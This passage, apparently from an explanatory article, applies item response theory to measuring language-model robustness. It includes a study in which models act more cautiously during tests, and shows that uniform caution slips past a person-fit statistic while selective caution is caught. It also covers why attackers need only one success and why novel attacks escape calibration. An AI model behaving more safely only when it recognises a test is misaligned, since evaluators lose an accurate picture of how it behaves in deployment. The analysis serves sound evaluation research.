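A better comparison might use language models trained with the same amount of compute but given different safety training. The Stanford AIMS Lab reports that θ on capability benchmarks rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so these models should be about equally capable. If they still differed in robustness, and ranked in the same order on several adversarial tests, capability could not explain the differences.

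### Caution during the test

A language model may also be more careful when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's response pattern is given its θ. A model that fails easy scenarios and passes hard ones scores poorly on this statistic even if its total score is normal. They instructed models to be especially cautious, either throughout a test or only in part of it, and chose a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

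The statistic flagged more than nine in ten of the runs with selective caution, but only about a third of those with uniform caution. The reason is visible in the Rasch equation. If caution adds a constant c to the log-odds of a safe response on every scenario, then

P(safe) = σ(θ + c − b),

which is exactly the equation for a model whose robustness is θ + c. In the experiment, uniform caution typically raised the estimate of θ by 1.7 logits. A model can therefore fit perfectly and still behave quite differently once the test is over.

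Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught most of the uniform cases. This works only if the model behaved normally in the earlier test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that their models were following instructions and that a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

### When one success is enough

An average trait may be the wrong thing to measure for security, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a language model resists each of 100 perturbations 99% of the time. If the results are independent, it resists all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under the Rasch model, it would need about 4.6 more logits of robustness (the natural logarithm of 100) to resist all 100 with 99% probability.

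If a model resists 100 independent perturbations with an average probability of 99%, its chance of resisting all of them is at most 37%, because the product of the probabilities is largest when they are equal. A model that always resists 99 of the perturbations and never resists the last one has the same average, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed. If the perturbations tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of resisting all of them is higher than the product.

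A defender of item response theory can reply that a calibrated item response model provides the separate probability for each attack that this calculation needs. Suppose a tested model has robustness θ = 3 and faces 100 perturbations with discrimination a = 1, of which 99 have difficulty b = −5 and one has b = 3. The average share of safe responses is 99.5%, but the chance of resisting all 100 is only 48%, and almost all the risk comes from the one hard perturbation. If the developer made it as easy to resist as the others, the chance of resisting all 100 would rise to 97%, while the average would improve by less than half a percentage point. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that averaging over very unequal items can turn exponential curves over repeated tries into a much slower power law.

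Such estimates depend on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check. The two-parameter model assumes that a sufficiently robust language model almost never fails, while a four-parameter version allows for occasional slips at any level of robustness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the four-parameter version never improved on the simpler one, but they had only one response per scenario from each of about 170 language models, too few to detect a slip rate of 0.1% on a scenario. At that slip rate, a language model would resist all of 1,000 independent attacks at most 37% of the time, however high its θ.

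The calculation also covers only the attacks in the sample. A new attack has no estimated difficulty, so evaluators can at best assume that it comes from the same pool as the old ones. Even under that assumption, if they have calibrated 100 attacks and attackers invent another 100, there is an even chance that the hardest of the 200 is new. Real attackers do better than random draws because they study what has failed and search for something different. Changes not intended as attacks can matter as much, as the personality prompts did for Llama-2-7B.
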